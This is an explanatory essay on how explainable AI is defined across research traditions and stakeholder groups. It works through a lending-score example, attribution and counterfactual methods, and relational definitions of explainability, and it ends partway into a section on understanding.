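# How explainability of AI systems is defined and compared across stakeholder groups

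## What explainable AI is and why its definitions differ

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops and studies ways of making AI systems understandable to people. A system is explainable if explanations can make it understandable to someone. Researchers, companies and legislators agree on little beyond this. They use the word for different things, so one group may call a system explainable when another would not.

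Different groups want explanations for different reasons. Engineers want them to find the fault when a system fails. A doctor who follows a program's advice is morally and legally responsible for the result, and so needs grounds for following it. Someone turned down by a bank wants to know whether the refusal was fair and whether anything can change it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) trace the field's recent revival to two problems. Users and outsiders could not tell how systems reached their decisions, and so might be unable to defend relying on them. Developers often did not understand the systems they had built.

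### From expert systems to machine learning

The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems, often in medicine. Because the rules were explicit, a program could record the ones it used and print them in English. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, worked this way. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, given what laboratory tests have already established about the organism, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW shows the rules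 behind any earlier finding.

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a programmer's tool. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe added a command for displaying the current rule to help debug the program, and that the idea of translating the rule into English for physicians came afterwards. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But physicians often got poor ones. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, examined traces from a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He found them cluttered with bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to an internal list, that were "more likely to confuse a physician-user than enlighten him". His main complaint was that a trace records what the program did but not the medical reasons for it, which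 the programmer knew but had not put into the program.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, noticed a different problem, which was that MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to who was asking or why. Their prototype used a rating of the user's expertise from 1 to 10 to choose the concepts in its explanations. A user at level 3 who asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones got a two-step answer, which expanded to four steps if the user asked for more detail.

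Preece, Harborne and colleagues note in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers, like other users, often found traces hard to interpret. By the time better methods arrived, the expert systems boom was largely over, and the methods had little effect.

Interest in explainability returned in the 2010s with machine learning, in which a program derives its model from data instead of following rules written by an expert. DARPA formulated a research programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme was aimed at end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue a lead that software has recommended. Under its definition, an explainable system can give a human user its rationale, make its strengths and weaknesses clear, and leave the user with an idea of how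 it will behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). This definition is demanding because most explanations, as Mueller and colleagues observe, justify a single decision, while most users may want help predicting the next one.

### One refusal, three explanations

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. A lender scores each applicant by a formula and approves the loan when the score is at least 0:

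score = 0.1 × income in thousands of pounds − missed payments − 3.5

An applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 3 − 1 − 3.5 = −1.5, and the lender refuses.

The lender could explain the refusal by sharing the formula. Anyone comfortable with arithmetic could then check the result and calculate it for any other applicant. They could also see that the formula gives one missed payment the same weight as £10,000 of income.

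Or the lender could offer a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Contributions must be measured from a starting point, here an average applicant who earns £40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and scores exactly 0.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
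| Sum | | | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and income accounts for most of it. This result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Someone with an income of £35,000 and no missed payments also scores 0, and compared with that person, the same method gives −0.5 for income and −1.0 for the missed payment. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, but the main cause is income in the first and the missed payment in the second.

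A third possibility is a letter that reads only, "With an income of £45,000 you would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. The applicant can use it without any mathematics, but it leaves out every other route to approval. An income of £35,000 with a clean record would also have been enough, though a clean record alone would not, since the score would still have been −0.5.

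All three explanations are true of the same decision, but none of them explains why one missed payment should count as much as £10,000 of income. Swartout criticized traces for the same omission.

Real systems usually have far more inputs than this example and no formula that a person could read. Researchers therefore often produce a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method to a trained model. LIME, one of the best-known methods, generates many slightly altered copies of the case in question, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for cases close to the original. Preece and colleagues warn that the result can look much like an explanation drawn from the model's inner workings, and that whoever shows it to users should make clear that it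 is an approximation.

SHAP extends the attribution in the table to models whose inputs interact. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It switches the inputs from background values to the applicant's own, one at a time and in all possible orders, and averages the change in output that each input brings. In practice, implementations often approximate this average. The loan formula only adds and subtracts, so the order makes no difference and SHAP would return the same −1.0 and −0.5. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. Someone has to define "smallest", since the data do not determine how many pounds of income equal one missed payment. Many of these methods also rule out changes that no applicant could make, such as becoming younger.

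### Explainability, interpretability, transparency, opacity

Researchers have never agreed on the terms for explainable AI. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) find that researchers frequently use explainability, interpretability and transparency interchangeably. A House of Lords committee found the same mixed usage among its expert witnesses in 2017 and, as Preece and colleagues report, chose another term, "intelligibility", to cover them all. According to Preece and colleagues, people who study the theory of neural networks tend to say interpretability, while those who build applications use both interpretability and explainability.

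Other writers distinguish the two terms. They call a model interpretable when a person can read its structure, as with the loan formula, and explainable when nobody can read it and it needs a method such as LIME. In this usage the words are nearly opposites, because only a model that is not interpretable needs explaining. DARPA's usage was different again, since Gunning and Aha list interpretable models as one of the programme's three strategies for improving explainability, alongside modified forms of deep learning and methods that infer a simpler model from a black box. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model is explainable unless the writer says which usage is meant.

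Transparency usually means that people can see how a system works, and opacity that something prevents them from knowing or understanding some aspect of it. In a list cited by Mueller and colleagues, the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguishes confidentiality, where a company keeps its algorithm secret, from complexity, where experts understand the algorithm well but a layperson cannot follow it. Publishing the loan formula would end its confidentiality, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would do little to help a layperson understand it. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, similarly argues that anyone with access can inspect every bit of a machine-learned model and still not understand it. He calls this lack of understanding "epistemic opacity". Because understanding always belongs to a particular person, he treats transparency as relative to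 what that person knows.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) tried to measure how far research communities differed in their discussion of explanation. They searched the proceedings of conferences on computational linguistics, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science from 2007 to 2016 for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and looked at which words appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match. Cognitive scientists used "explain" and "explanation" at a much higher rate than the others, near words like "participant" and "task". In linguistics the neighbouring words were "features" and "examples", and in neural-network research they related to methods, algorithms and results. This is thin evidence about definitions, because a search for "explain" also catches papers that explain something other than an AI system,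 and neighbouring words cannot show what an author meant by a term. It is better evidence of how unevenly the communities discussed the subject as the current wave of research was beginning.

Doran and colleagues then drew distinctions that are more useful than the counts, and the refused loan illustrates them well. An opaque system gives its user no view of how inputs lead to outputs, so the applicant receives only a refusal. An interpretable system lets the user study the mathematics, as with the published formula. A comprehensible system outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its result, and the user has to work out from them how the inputs led to the result. A refusal slip marked "income, missed payment" would qualify, even if the model stayed completely hidden.

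Doran and colleagues argue that the choice between an interpretable system and a comprehensible one depends on the user's background and purpose. In their example, a doctor tells a patient about the main indications in the test results but can take a colleague through the technical steps from results to diagnosis. They add a fourth notion, the "truly explainable" system, which would itself produce the line of reasoning that the other kinds leave to the user. The loan formula does not meet this standard, because a reader still has to turn it into an explanation. People who equate explainability with readable structure would consider the same formula about as explainable as a model can be.

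### The people around the loan

Almost any system has counterparts to the doctor's two audiences. Stakeholders are the people who build, deploy, use or regulate a system or who live with its decisions. They are commonly divided into five groups, all of which are present in the loan case.

The developer built the scoring model and wants to know whether it works as intended. A developer who can see the formula would quickly notice if, say, someone had entered incomes in pounds instead of thousands, an error that would get nearly everyone approved. The deployer is the bank, which has to defend the model to customers and authorities and may want to keep its details from competitors. The user is the loan officer, who sees −1.5 on a screen and must decide whether to follow it. The affected person is the applicant, who may never see the system at all. The regulator checks whether the bank treats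 applicants lawfully, which requires information about thousands of decisions more than about this one. Other authors divide the groups differently; Preece and colleagues, for example, would count the loan officer, the bank's director and the applicant all as users.

The three explanations are not equally useful to these people. The applicant can act on the sentence about £45,000, but the regulator learns almost nothing from it. The formula suits the developer but may be useless to an applicant who does not read formulas. None of the three would help the bank's director find out how often the model turns away people who would have repaid, because they explain only the refusal.

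Researchers disagree about whether a system can simply be explainable, or only explainable to someone, in some respect and in some form. Some conclude that "explainable" is incomplete without these further terms, just as "taller" is incomplete without something to compare against. Others judge explainability by whether people came to understand what they wanted to understand and could do what they set out to do. Still others reply that explainability is a fact about the models, since a loan formula is readable and a large neural network is not, whoever is looking.

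## Explainability as a relation between system, aspect, audience and representation

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines explainability in terms of both the audience and the thing explained. The definition draws on discussions among computer scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl in January 2019 about how to make software explainable when it controls machines such as cars. Bohlender and Köhl begin by observing that people want explanations because they do not understand something about a system. An explanation therefore has to address a particular aspect of the system and a particular audience, and no single explanation covers a system as a whole.

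Their main example is a satnav that takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. The driver cannot see why the route leaves the motorway. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the log is too long and too technical for most drivers. A symbol on the map marking the accident would be enough for them. Whether the log explains the detour therefore depends on who is reading it.

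### The definitions of 2019

Bohlender and Köhl define a representation E of some information I as an explanation of X for a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X as a result. X, called the explanandum, is whatever needs explaining. It can be a single decision, how a system behaves under certain conditions, or how to get the system to do something.

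A system S is explainable by a means M, with respect to an aspect X and an audience G, if and only if M can produce a representation E that explains X to G. The means can be another program or a human expert, such as the engineer who writes a car's manual. If M is the system itself, Bohlender and Köhl call the system self-explainable.

They separate information from its representation because the two can fail independently. In their sense, which they trace to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, information is always true. A street map carries information about the streets because different streets would have led to a different map, and it carries the same information whoever looks at it. A representation can misrepresent, and parts of it may carry no information, such as the colour a designer chose for the streets. An explanation can therefore fail because it lacks the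 relevant information, because it misstates it, or because the audience cannot take it in, as when spoken directions contain everything a driver needs but the driver is deaf.

These definitions depend mainly on understanding, and Bohlender and Köhl deliberately leave open what it consists of. Engineers can judge for themselves what makes them understand a system, but a designer should consult psychologists about what helps ordinary users understand it. Bohlender and Köhl insist that understanding is more than a feeling of having understood. One way to check is to see what people can do after an explanation, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug. This test can mislead, because an engineer who is given the fix can apply it without understanding the bug.

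Some philosophers judge the quality of an explanation independently of its audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) contrasts its approach with James Woodward's, in which context only settles which contrast a question is about, such as why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. After that, the quality of an explanation does not depend on who is talking to whom. Bohlender and Köhl could accept part of this, since the information in their account is also the same for everyone. But a true and complete causal account that nobody in the audience can follow could be an excellent explanation by Woodward's standard, while by the 2019 definition it is not yet an explanation for that audience.

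Bohlender and Köhl use their variables to sort research by what it contributes. Psychologists, specialists in human-machine interaction and researchers in automatic text generation work on the representation E, since they study how to present information so that people understand it. XAI researchers mostly work on obtaining the information, because it is not available in usable form from a trained neural network. Software engineers design systems that make explanations easier to produce, for instance by having a program record its goals and the assumptions it acts on. Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must achieve before it is built, work out how to include explainability in the specification. Researchers in formal verification could check whether the explanations are accurate enough.

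Under this scheme, a better way of computing SHAP values does not compete with a study of whether people can read bar charts, because the first concerns information and the second concerns representation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of the Dagstuhl seminar, likewise separates choosing a representation for a group from producing it from the extracted information. The scheme also exposes a gap for non-experts. Bohlender and Köhl observe that many existing XAI methods produce technical explanations that only experts can use.

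### The loan with the variables filled in

In the loan case, S is the scoring model and X might be the refusal. The developer, the loan officer and the applicant are different target groups and are also likely to ask about different things. The table gives one plausible combination for each.

| Audience | What they want to understand | A representation that could work | One that would probably fail |
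|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model calculates scores as intended | The formula | The sentence about £45,000, which fits many different formulas |
| Loan officer | Which inputs pulled this score down | The attribution, with the average applicant stated | The formula as program code, if the officer does not read code |
| Applicant | What would have changed the decision | The sentence about £45,000 | The attribution, which does not state how much more income would be enough |

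Changing the entry in any column can change whether the system counts as explainable. The sentence about £45,000 explains to the applicant what income would have been enough, but not why missed payments count. An applicant who is an accountant might get more from the formula than the loan officer does.

The formula, the attribution and the counterfactual differ in information, in the strict sense of 2019, as well as in representation. Anyone with the formula and the applicant's data can work out the counterfactual sentence about £45,000, and if they also have the average applicant's data, they can work out the attribution. But nobody can work out the formula from the sentence.

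The formula and this note present the same information in two forms: "You get one point for every £10,000 you earn and lose one for each missed payment. You need 3.5 points." Both give the same verdict for every possible applicant, and a reader can derive either from the other. But some people who would give up on the formula could use the note without help, so for them only the note is an explanation.

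### Adding a context and an explainer

To be testable, an explainability requirement for a lending system has to say more than that the system "shall be explainable". It could say, for example, that a letter must enable applicants without mathematical training to understand what income would have got them the loan. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) examines how to collect, specify and verify such requirements, using an imagined hiring system as its example. A non-functional requirement concerns how well a system does its job, such as how fast or secure it is, rather than what the job is. Köhl, Baum and colleagues hoped that this work would eventually lead to a standard process for certifying systems as explainable.

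*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) compares several earlier definitions and shows two changes in their version. Their version distinguishes the explanandum from the aspect of it that needs explaining, so one could ask about the causes of the refusal or about its fairness. It also adds a context C in which the means has to produce the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl had planned to add contexts, because people may understand a complicated matter in an afternoon but not in a minute.

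The definition in *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) keeps the context but replaces the means with an explainer. Under this definition, a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can enable A to understand X in that context by giving A a corpus of information I. The letter E, which stood for the representation in 2019, here stands for the explainer. The context consists of a person, a system, a task and an environment, and factors such as time pressure and high stakes shape it. A loan officer with a queue at the counter and the same officer preparing for an appeal hearing are in different contexts, and an explanation that works in one may not work in the other.

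The definition came from a literature review and a workshop. Chazette and colleagues searched for relevant papers in computer science, philosophy and psychology, finding 104 by hand and another 125 by following references and citations. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022), a longer version of the study, gives the period covered as January 1984 to March 2020. They grouped the definitions in these 229 papers and presented the groups to six philosophers and psychologists, most of whom did research on explanation. Each of the six had written their own definition about a week earlier, so that the findings would not influence it. In a four-hour workshop, they compared their definitions with those from the literature and discussed the differences until they reached a consensus. A separate workshop with seven software engineers covered how explainability affects other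 qualities of a system, such as safety and usability.

This makes the definition a well-informed proposal rather than a finding about what most researchers mean. Chazette and colleagues report high agreement among themselves, with scores of 0.81 and 0.87 where 1 is perfect agreement, but only on which papers to include. They also say that the literature contains several complementary definitions. The similarity to the earlier versions is weak confirmation, because Chazette and colleagues built on the definition by Köhl and colleagues, and Speith co-wrote both papers.

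Perhaps the most useful part of the review by Chazette and colleagues is its list of nine kinds of aspect that people want explained. Each has a counterpart in the loan case.

| Aspect | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| The system in general | A program that scores applicants and approves or refuses them |
| Its reasoning processes | The steps of weighting the income, subtracting the missed payments and comparing the result with 0 |
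| Its inner logic, or how inputs relate to outputs | A higher income raises the score and a missed payment lowers it |
| The model's internals | The numbers 0.1, 1 and 3.5 |
| Its intention | To lend to people who will repay |
| Its behaviour | What it does when an application arrives |
| Its decision | The refusal, and the criteria behind it |
| Its performance | How often it refuses people who would have repaid |
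| Its knowledge about the user or the world | The recorded income of £30,000 and the one missed payment |

The formula covers several of these rows because the model is small. A neural network's internal numbers would not cover all of the same rows, because they do not show how a given input affects the output. Even a complete formula would not cover the model's performance, which depends on what borrowers later do.

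The list is not complete. Droste, Deters and colleagues argue in *Peeking Outside the Black-Box* that XAI researchers usually explain only the model and its outputs, while users may also need to know how to operate a system, what its technical terms mean and what happens to their data. In their example, a patient uses a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If the patient does not know how to take a suitable photograph, the diagnosis may be wrong, and explaining the diagnosis would not prevent that. Similarly, a loan applicant might not know whether a payment that arrived two days late counts as missed.

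### What "a corpus of information" leaves out

The 2021 definition no longer includes representations and equates the explanation with the corpus of information itself. The formula and the note about points contain the same information, but an applicant understands only the note. Under the 2019 definition, only one of these representations, the note, is an explanation for this applicant. Under the 2021 definition, the applicant has received the same explanation twice and understood it once. One can still attribute the difference to how the explainer gave the information, or to the context, but the definition has no separate term for it.

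In the 2022 version, Chazette and colleagues write that a diagnostic system meant for patients may have to avoid medical terminology, and they include forms of presentation among the decisions designers have to make. Leaving form out of the definition therefore mainly makes the definition less precise. A requirements engineer who works through its variables would be prompted to ask about the aspect, the addressee, the context and the explainer, but not about the form.

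The change also weakens a safeguard. In 2019, information was true by definition, so only a representation could mislead. Chazette and colleagues do not say that information must be true, and in ordinary usage a body of information can contain errors. If it does, the only remaining protection is the requirement that the addressee really understands.

The looser wording has the advantage of fitting explanations that develop through conversation. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) treats explaining as a social process in which the explainer and the person asking build the explanation together, step by step. Such an explanation is better described as a corpus of information that grows with every question than as a finished representation, such as a single chart or letter, that one person hands to the other to process.

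*In Terms of Explainability* again refers to an explanation that a system produces, and deliberately drops the term "information". It also distinguishes the explaining system from the system being explained, gives each its own context, and adds a goal. In the loan case, the explaining system might be the software that writes the bank's letters. The two contexts differ because the scoring model used the data it had on the day of the decision, while the applicant reads the letter at home a week later. The goal matters because an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs a different letter from one who wants to apply again.

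### A formal version

All of these definitions depend on the word "understand". A pattern from Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, replaces it with a logical test, and Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, apply the pattern to the design of software and hardware. The addressee A has a model of how the system behaves, M_A, and beliefs about the situation, B_A. (M now stands for a model and not for the means of producing an explanation.) A observes a phenomenon T that does not follow from the two. An explanation X succeeds if it fills the gap:

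M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so T must be true whenever everything to the left of the symbol is true. The test does not require the addressee to have a mind, so the addressee can be a machine. Fey and colleagues intended this, and they also required that a technical system be able to compute the explanation efficiently.

Suppose the applicant knows that the lender calculates 0.1 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 3.5, subtracts any penalties, and refuses if the result is below 0. The applicant also knows that they earn £30,000 and have missed one payment, but does not know that missed payments are penalised. Without penalties the score would be 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the applicant can only conclude that it is −0.5 or lower. The lender then reports a score of −1.5, which is T. T does not follow from what the applicant knows. Let X be "each missed payment lowers the score by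 one point, and there are no other penalties". The applicant can now calculate −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the explanation succeeds.

The result is different if T is the refusal rather than the exact score. The applicant can derive the refusal without X, because the income alone puts the score below 0, so by this test they need no explanation of it. But they may well believe that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, when with a missed payment on record they would need £45,000. They can therefore derive the refusal without understanding it, and the result of the test depends heavily on how one describes the phenomenon.

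An addressee may also believe something false. Suppose another applicant earns £40,000, has also missed one payment, and believes that only income counts. This applicant expects a score of 0.5 and an approval, but the real score is −0.5. Adding X to the applicant's beliefs would create a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so the test would be useless. For such cases Dominik and Drechsler write ⊕ instead of +, which means that X overwrites the mistaken belief. They call this a counterfactual explanation, although it need not name a change that would have led to approval.

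The formula alone would also allow an empty explanation, since "Your score is −1.5" entails that the score is −1.5. Dominik and Drechsler's own method uses specifications that engineers write as scenarios, with the starting conditions and actions first and the result last. To explain a result, the method finds the scenarios that end in it and avoids empty explanations by returning only their conditions and actions. In their case study, a program tries to store a number at memory address 34 and causes an error. The explanation is that the instruction needs an address divisible by four, and that address 24 would have worked. The case study shows that the method can be applied to a processor, but Dominik and Drechsler did not test whether engineers understood the explanations or found errors faster. Akbari and Drechsler (2026) note in *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical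 Systems* that Fey and colleagues did not evaluate the original pattern experimentally either.

*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) turns the idea into an algorithm for machines that explain themselves to other machines. In the paper's example, a wind park's control system gives a turbine a command, but the turbine does something else. The algorithm looks for conditions on the turbine's side, such as high wind, without which the turbine would have behaved as expected, and reports them as the explanation. Often several sets of conditions would explain the behavior, so the algorithm uses weights to choose one. A lender explaining a refusal has to make a similar choice, because more than one change would have reversed the decision.

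For a human audience, entailment covers only part of the relation, because an explanation can contain enough for the conclusion to follow without anyone drawing that conclusion. For example, someone who cannot do the arithmetic may have the whole formula and all the data and still not know why the lender refused the loan.

### Whether every system is explainable

The 2021 definition requires only that some explainer exist. A patient tutor could teach most applicants to understand a complicated scoring model within a year. If that is enough, almost every system is explainable to almost everyone, and the term does little to distinguish one system from another.

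Bohlender and Köhl hold that a system is explainable only if there is a means of producing the explanation, not just an explanation that exists in theory. That means needs reliable information about the system, presumably from deep inside it. Nobody has found this information for many aspects of large neural networks, so those aspects cannot yet be explained. Some things may be impossible to explain even in principle, for example because no program could compute the explanation.

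This does not help with systems that experts understand but the audience does not. In their 2022 paper, Chazette and colleagues discuss a diagnostic system that displays its findings to a patient who cannot interpret them, so a doctor steps in to explain. They concede that this system could be called explainable under their definition, but for their own purposes they consider only systems that explain themselves directly to their intended audience. A system meant for doctors is therefore explainable as soon as doctors understand it, while one meant for patients must make itself understood without a doctor's help.

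The objection fails once the explainer and the context are fixed in this way, because whether a letter works for an applicant who reads it in five minutes does not depend on what a tutor could achieve in a year. But the definition itself does not fix them, and Chazette and colleagues let whoever applies it decide where the system ends. A bank could count its telephone advisers as part of the system and declare the scoring model explainable because the advisers are patient. To prevent this, a requirement has to name the explainer and the time available.

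### Explanations that satisfy people but are false

Suppose the lender writes, "We only lend to people who earn £45,000 or more." This is false, because an applicant with a clean record needs only £35,000. But our applicant would find it clear, and as long as their one missed payment stays on record, they could use it to predict correctly which incomes the lender would accept from them. If an explanation is whatever makes people understand, this letter seems to count as one.

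Bohlender and Köhl would answer that the applicant only seems to understand. A faithful explanation gives the relevant information without misrepresenting it, but the letter describes a rule that does not exist. The error would become apparent if the applicant cleared their record and, at £40,000, did not bother to apply. Asking people about cases other than their own can therefore expose a false explanation that passes easier tests.

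The answer is sound but incomplete, because Bohlender and Köhl require truth only in their discussion. Their definition relies on the word "understand" to exclude falsehoods. The formal pattern does not require truth either. If the applicant falsely believed that the lender deducts a point from anyone who earns less than £31,000, that belief would also entail a score of −1.5. Stating truth as a separate condition would be safer.

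Requiring that explanations misrepresent nothing would rule out many useful ones. LIME's simple models, for example, are accurate only near a single case, and doctors leave out complications when they explain a diagnosis to a patient. If some inaccuracy is acceptable, deciding how much requires a theory of understanding, which the relational view needs but does not provide.

### Mixed audiences

The 2019 definition requires that *any* representative member of the group understand. Loan applicants include both accountants and people who avoid numbers. Almost no representation works for all of them, so if the definition is taken literally, hardly any system would be explainable to applicants.

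Bohlender and Köhl foresaw this, so they wrote "representative". A representative member has the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group. The accident symbol is still an explanation for drivers even if one driver has never learned to read a map. Requirements engineers regularly imagine typical users in the same way, because a definition that had to hold for every individual would hardly help a designer.

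Judging an explanation by whether a representative member of a group can understand it works if the group has a typical member. When half the applicants can use a formula and the other half cannot, there is no typical applicant, so the choice of representative determines whether the formula counts as an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a deaf driver. They say that whether a purely spoken explanation counts as an explanation for drivers depends on whether a representative driver must be able to hear. If so, a designer can meet the explainability requirement while leaving deaf drivers without an explanation.

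A better reply is to divide the group until its members are similar enough, and then require an explanation for each part. The lender could send everyone the note about points and attach the formula for those who want it. Chazette and colleagues' definition makes this easier because it refers to an addressee, who can be a single person, rather than a group. An explanation given in conversation could even adapt to someone who doesn't fit any group well. But then a claim that a system is explainable covers only the people for whom somebody has checked it, so a company with a million customers will have to generalize from a sample.

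### Degrees of explainability

The relational definitions classify a system only as explainable or not explainable for each combination of aspect, audience and representation. They don't provide levels, although people often say that one system is more explainable than another. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019), for instance, refers to a system's "level of explainability".

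Bohlender and Köhl leave levels of explainability to each field's standards. They expect each field to settle over time what systems must explain and to whom, so that "explainable" can be shorthand for meeting that standard. Certificates could then attest different levels. A basic certificate for lenders might require that applicants understand what would have changed the decision, and a higher one might also require that auditors understand the error rates. Setting these levels would require deciding what matters in lending, which the definition does not specify.

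The relation does allow some comparisons without such a standard. If one lender's system can explain everything that another's can, to the same people and in the same contexts, and something else too, it is more explainable in a clear sense. For example, publishing the formula and sending the sentence about £45,000 makes a system more explainable than sending the sentence alone. Many pairs of systems, however, cannot be ranked this way. If one lender only publishes the formula and another only sends the sentence, the first explains its system better to the developer or an outside expert, and the second explains its system better to most applicants. Neither system is more explainable overall unless somebody decides how much each audience counts.

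## Explainability judged by what stakeholders understand and want

Many researchers would decide which of two lenders explains its system better by how well each explanation helps the people concerned do what they want. For example, an applicant may want to borrow next year, and a regulator may want to rule out discrimination. A definition that lists audiences and aspects does not provide a way to make this comparison.

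*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) presents a model, based on this view, of how explanations are supposed to work. Langer, Oster and colleagues use the term "desiderata" for what stakeholders want from a system, such as fairness, safety or usability. In their model, explanations matter because they produce understanding, and understanding matters because it helps to satisfy desiderata.

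### From explanation method to satisfied desideratum

The model begins with an explainability approach, which is everything someone does to extract information from a system and present it to stakeholders. This might mean running an algorithm such as LIME or having an expert examine the system on other people's behalf. The approach provides explanatory information of a certain kind, such as causal or counterfactual, in a certain format. Stakeholders engage with the information and come to understand the system better, which then affects how far the system satisfies their desiderata.

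In the loan case, a counterfactual method finds that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. The applicant reads this in a letter, understands how far short their income falls, and can plan when to apply again.

Context affects two of these steps: how much people understand from the same information, and how much understanding a desideratum requires. Time pressure, stress and a heavy workload can reduce understanding. People usually need to understand more when money, relationships or rights are at stake, and they ask for more information after an unfavourable outcome. Langer and colleagues cite Kizilcec's finding that explanatory information changed how fair people thought an outcome was only if the outcome had violated their expectations.

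A lender can use the model to find out why an explanation failed. Suppose applicants who receive counterfactual letters still complain that their refusals are unfair. If they cannot say what would have got them the loan, the lender should improve the letter or the method behind it. If they can, a clearer letter will not help, because an explanation can only improve understanding. The lender may have to change the scoring model instead.

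A loan officer has to understand a score before explaining it to an applicant, so the process of explanation and understanding happens twice. Langer and colleagues point out that regulators will also sometimes rely on such an intermediary instead of using the system themselves.

More understanding does not always satisfy more desiderata. Job applicants who understand how a selection test works may be able to game it. In an earlier experiment by Langer and other colleagues, extra information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. A regulator might welcome that result, but the company using the system would not.

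### Being fair and being able to tell

Langer and colleagues distinguish two facets of satisfying a desideratum. The substantial facet concerns the system itself, such as whether a scoring model is fair, while the epistemic facet concerns what a stakeholder can know, such as whether an applicant can tell how fair the model is.

Suppose "fair" means that an applicant's sex makes no difference to the score. The loan formula contains only income and missed payments, so it is fair in this sense, but applicants cannot tell while the lender keeps it secret. Publishing it would provide the epistemic facet without changing anyone's score. If the formula also deducted half a point from women, publishing it would reveal the unfairness, but women would still lose that half point until someone removed the deduction.

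For some desiderata, the facets are closely linked. Understanding a score contributes directly to a loan officer's autonomy, because the officer can decide more independently whether to follow it. For trust, one facet can increase while the other decreases. Officers who learn where a model tends to fail can better judge how far to trust it, and may therefore trust it less.

Langer and colleagues claim that explanatory information can contribute to the epistemic facet of every desideratum, but not to every substantial facet. The first part of this claim is plausible only if "explanatory information" is defined very broadly. Fairness can also mean that, among applicants who would have repaid, the lender does not refuse women more often than men. Even someone who understands the formula perfectly cannot tell whether the lender meets this standard. To find out, the lender would need repayment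 records and a way to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Such data would be evidence about the system, but they would not explain it in any ordinary sense.

### Many claims and few tests

Langer and colleagues found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that describe XAI as indispensable for satisfying some desideratum. Their table lists 29 desiderata and the stakeholders most likely to hold each. For example, they assign usability and privacy to users, verification and robustness to developers, and legal compliance to deployers. They assign fairness and informed consent to both affected people and regulators. When a publication did not identify who held a desideratum, they chose the stakeholders themselves, mostly by common sense. The table is therefore better evidence of what researchers think stakeholders want than of what stakeholders actually want.

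Most of the publications claim that explanations help without testing it. Trust has by far the longest entry in the table:

| What the sources offer on explanations and trust | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| A claim that explanations help, without a test | 67 |
| Evidence that they help | 2 |
| Mixed results, with some approaches helping and others not | 3 |
| Inconclusive results, such as an effect that was not statistically significant | 6 |

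As of 2021, only 11 of these 78 sources had tested the claim, and two of the 11 clearly supported it. Explanations may still affect trust, since an inconclusive study could have been too small to detect an effect.

Some of the difficulty may lie in what researchers measure. The table gives the desideratum as "calibrate appropriate trust", meaning that people should trust a system when it deserves trust and not otherwise. If explanations lead loan officers to trust a good model more and a bad model less, their average trust across the two models might not change, even though the explanations worked.

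Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives another reason not to expect a simple link between understanding and trust. Trusting a system means deciding to accept its output and act on it, and this decision depends on people's goals, resources and attitude to risk as well as on what they understand. Two loan officers who understand a score equally well may treat it differently if only one would lose their job over a bad loan.

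### What it means to understand a model

Langer and colleagues make understanding the central step of their model, but they leave its definition to a long-running debate in philosophy. They suggest examining people's mental models, their ideas of how a system works, for gaps and misconceptions.

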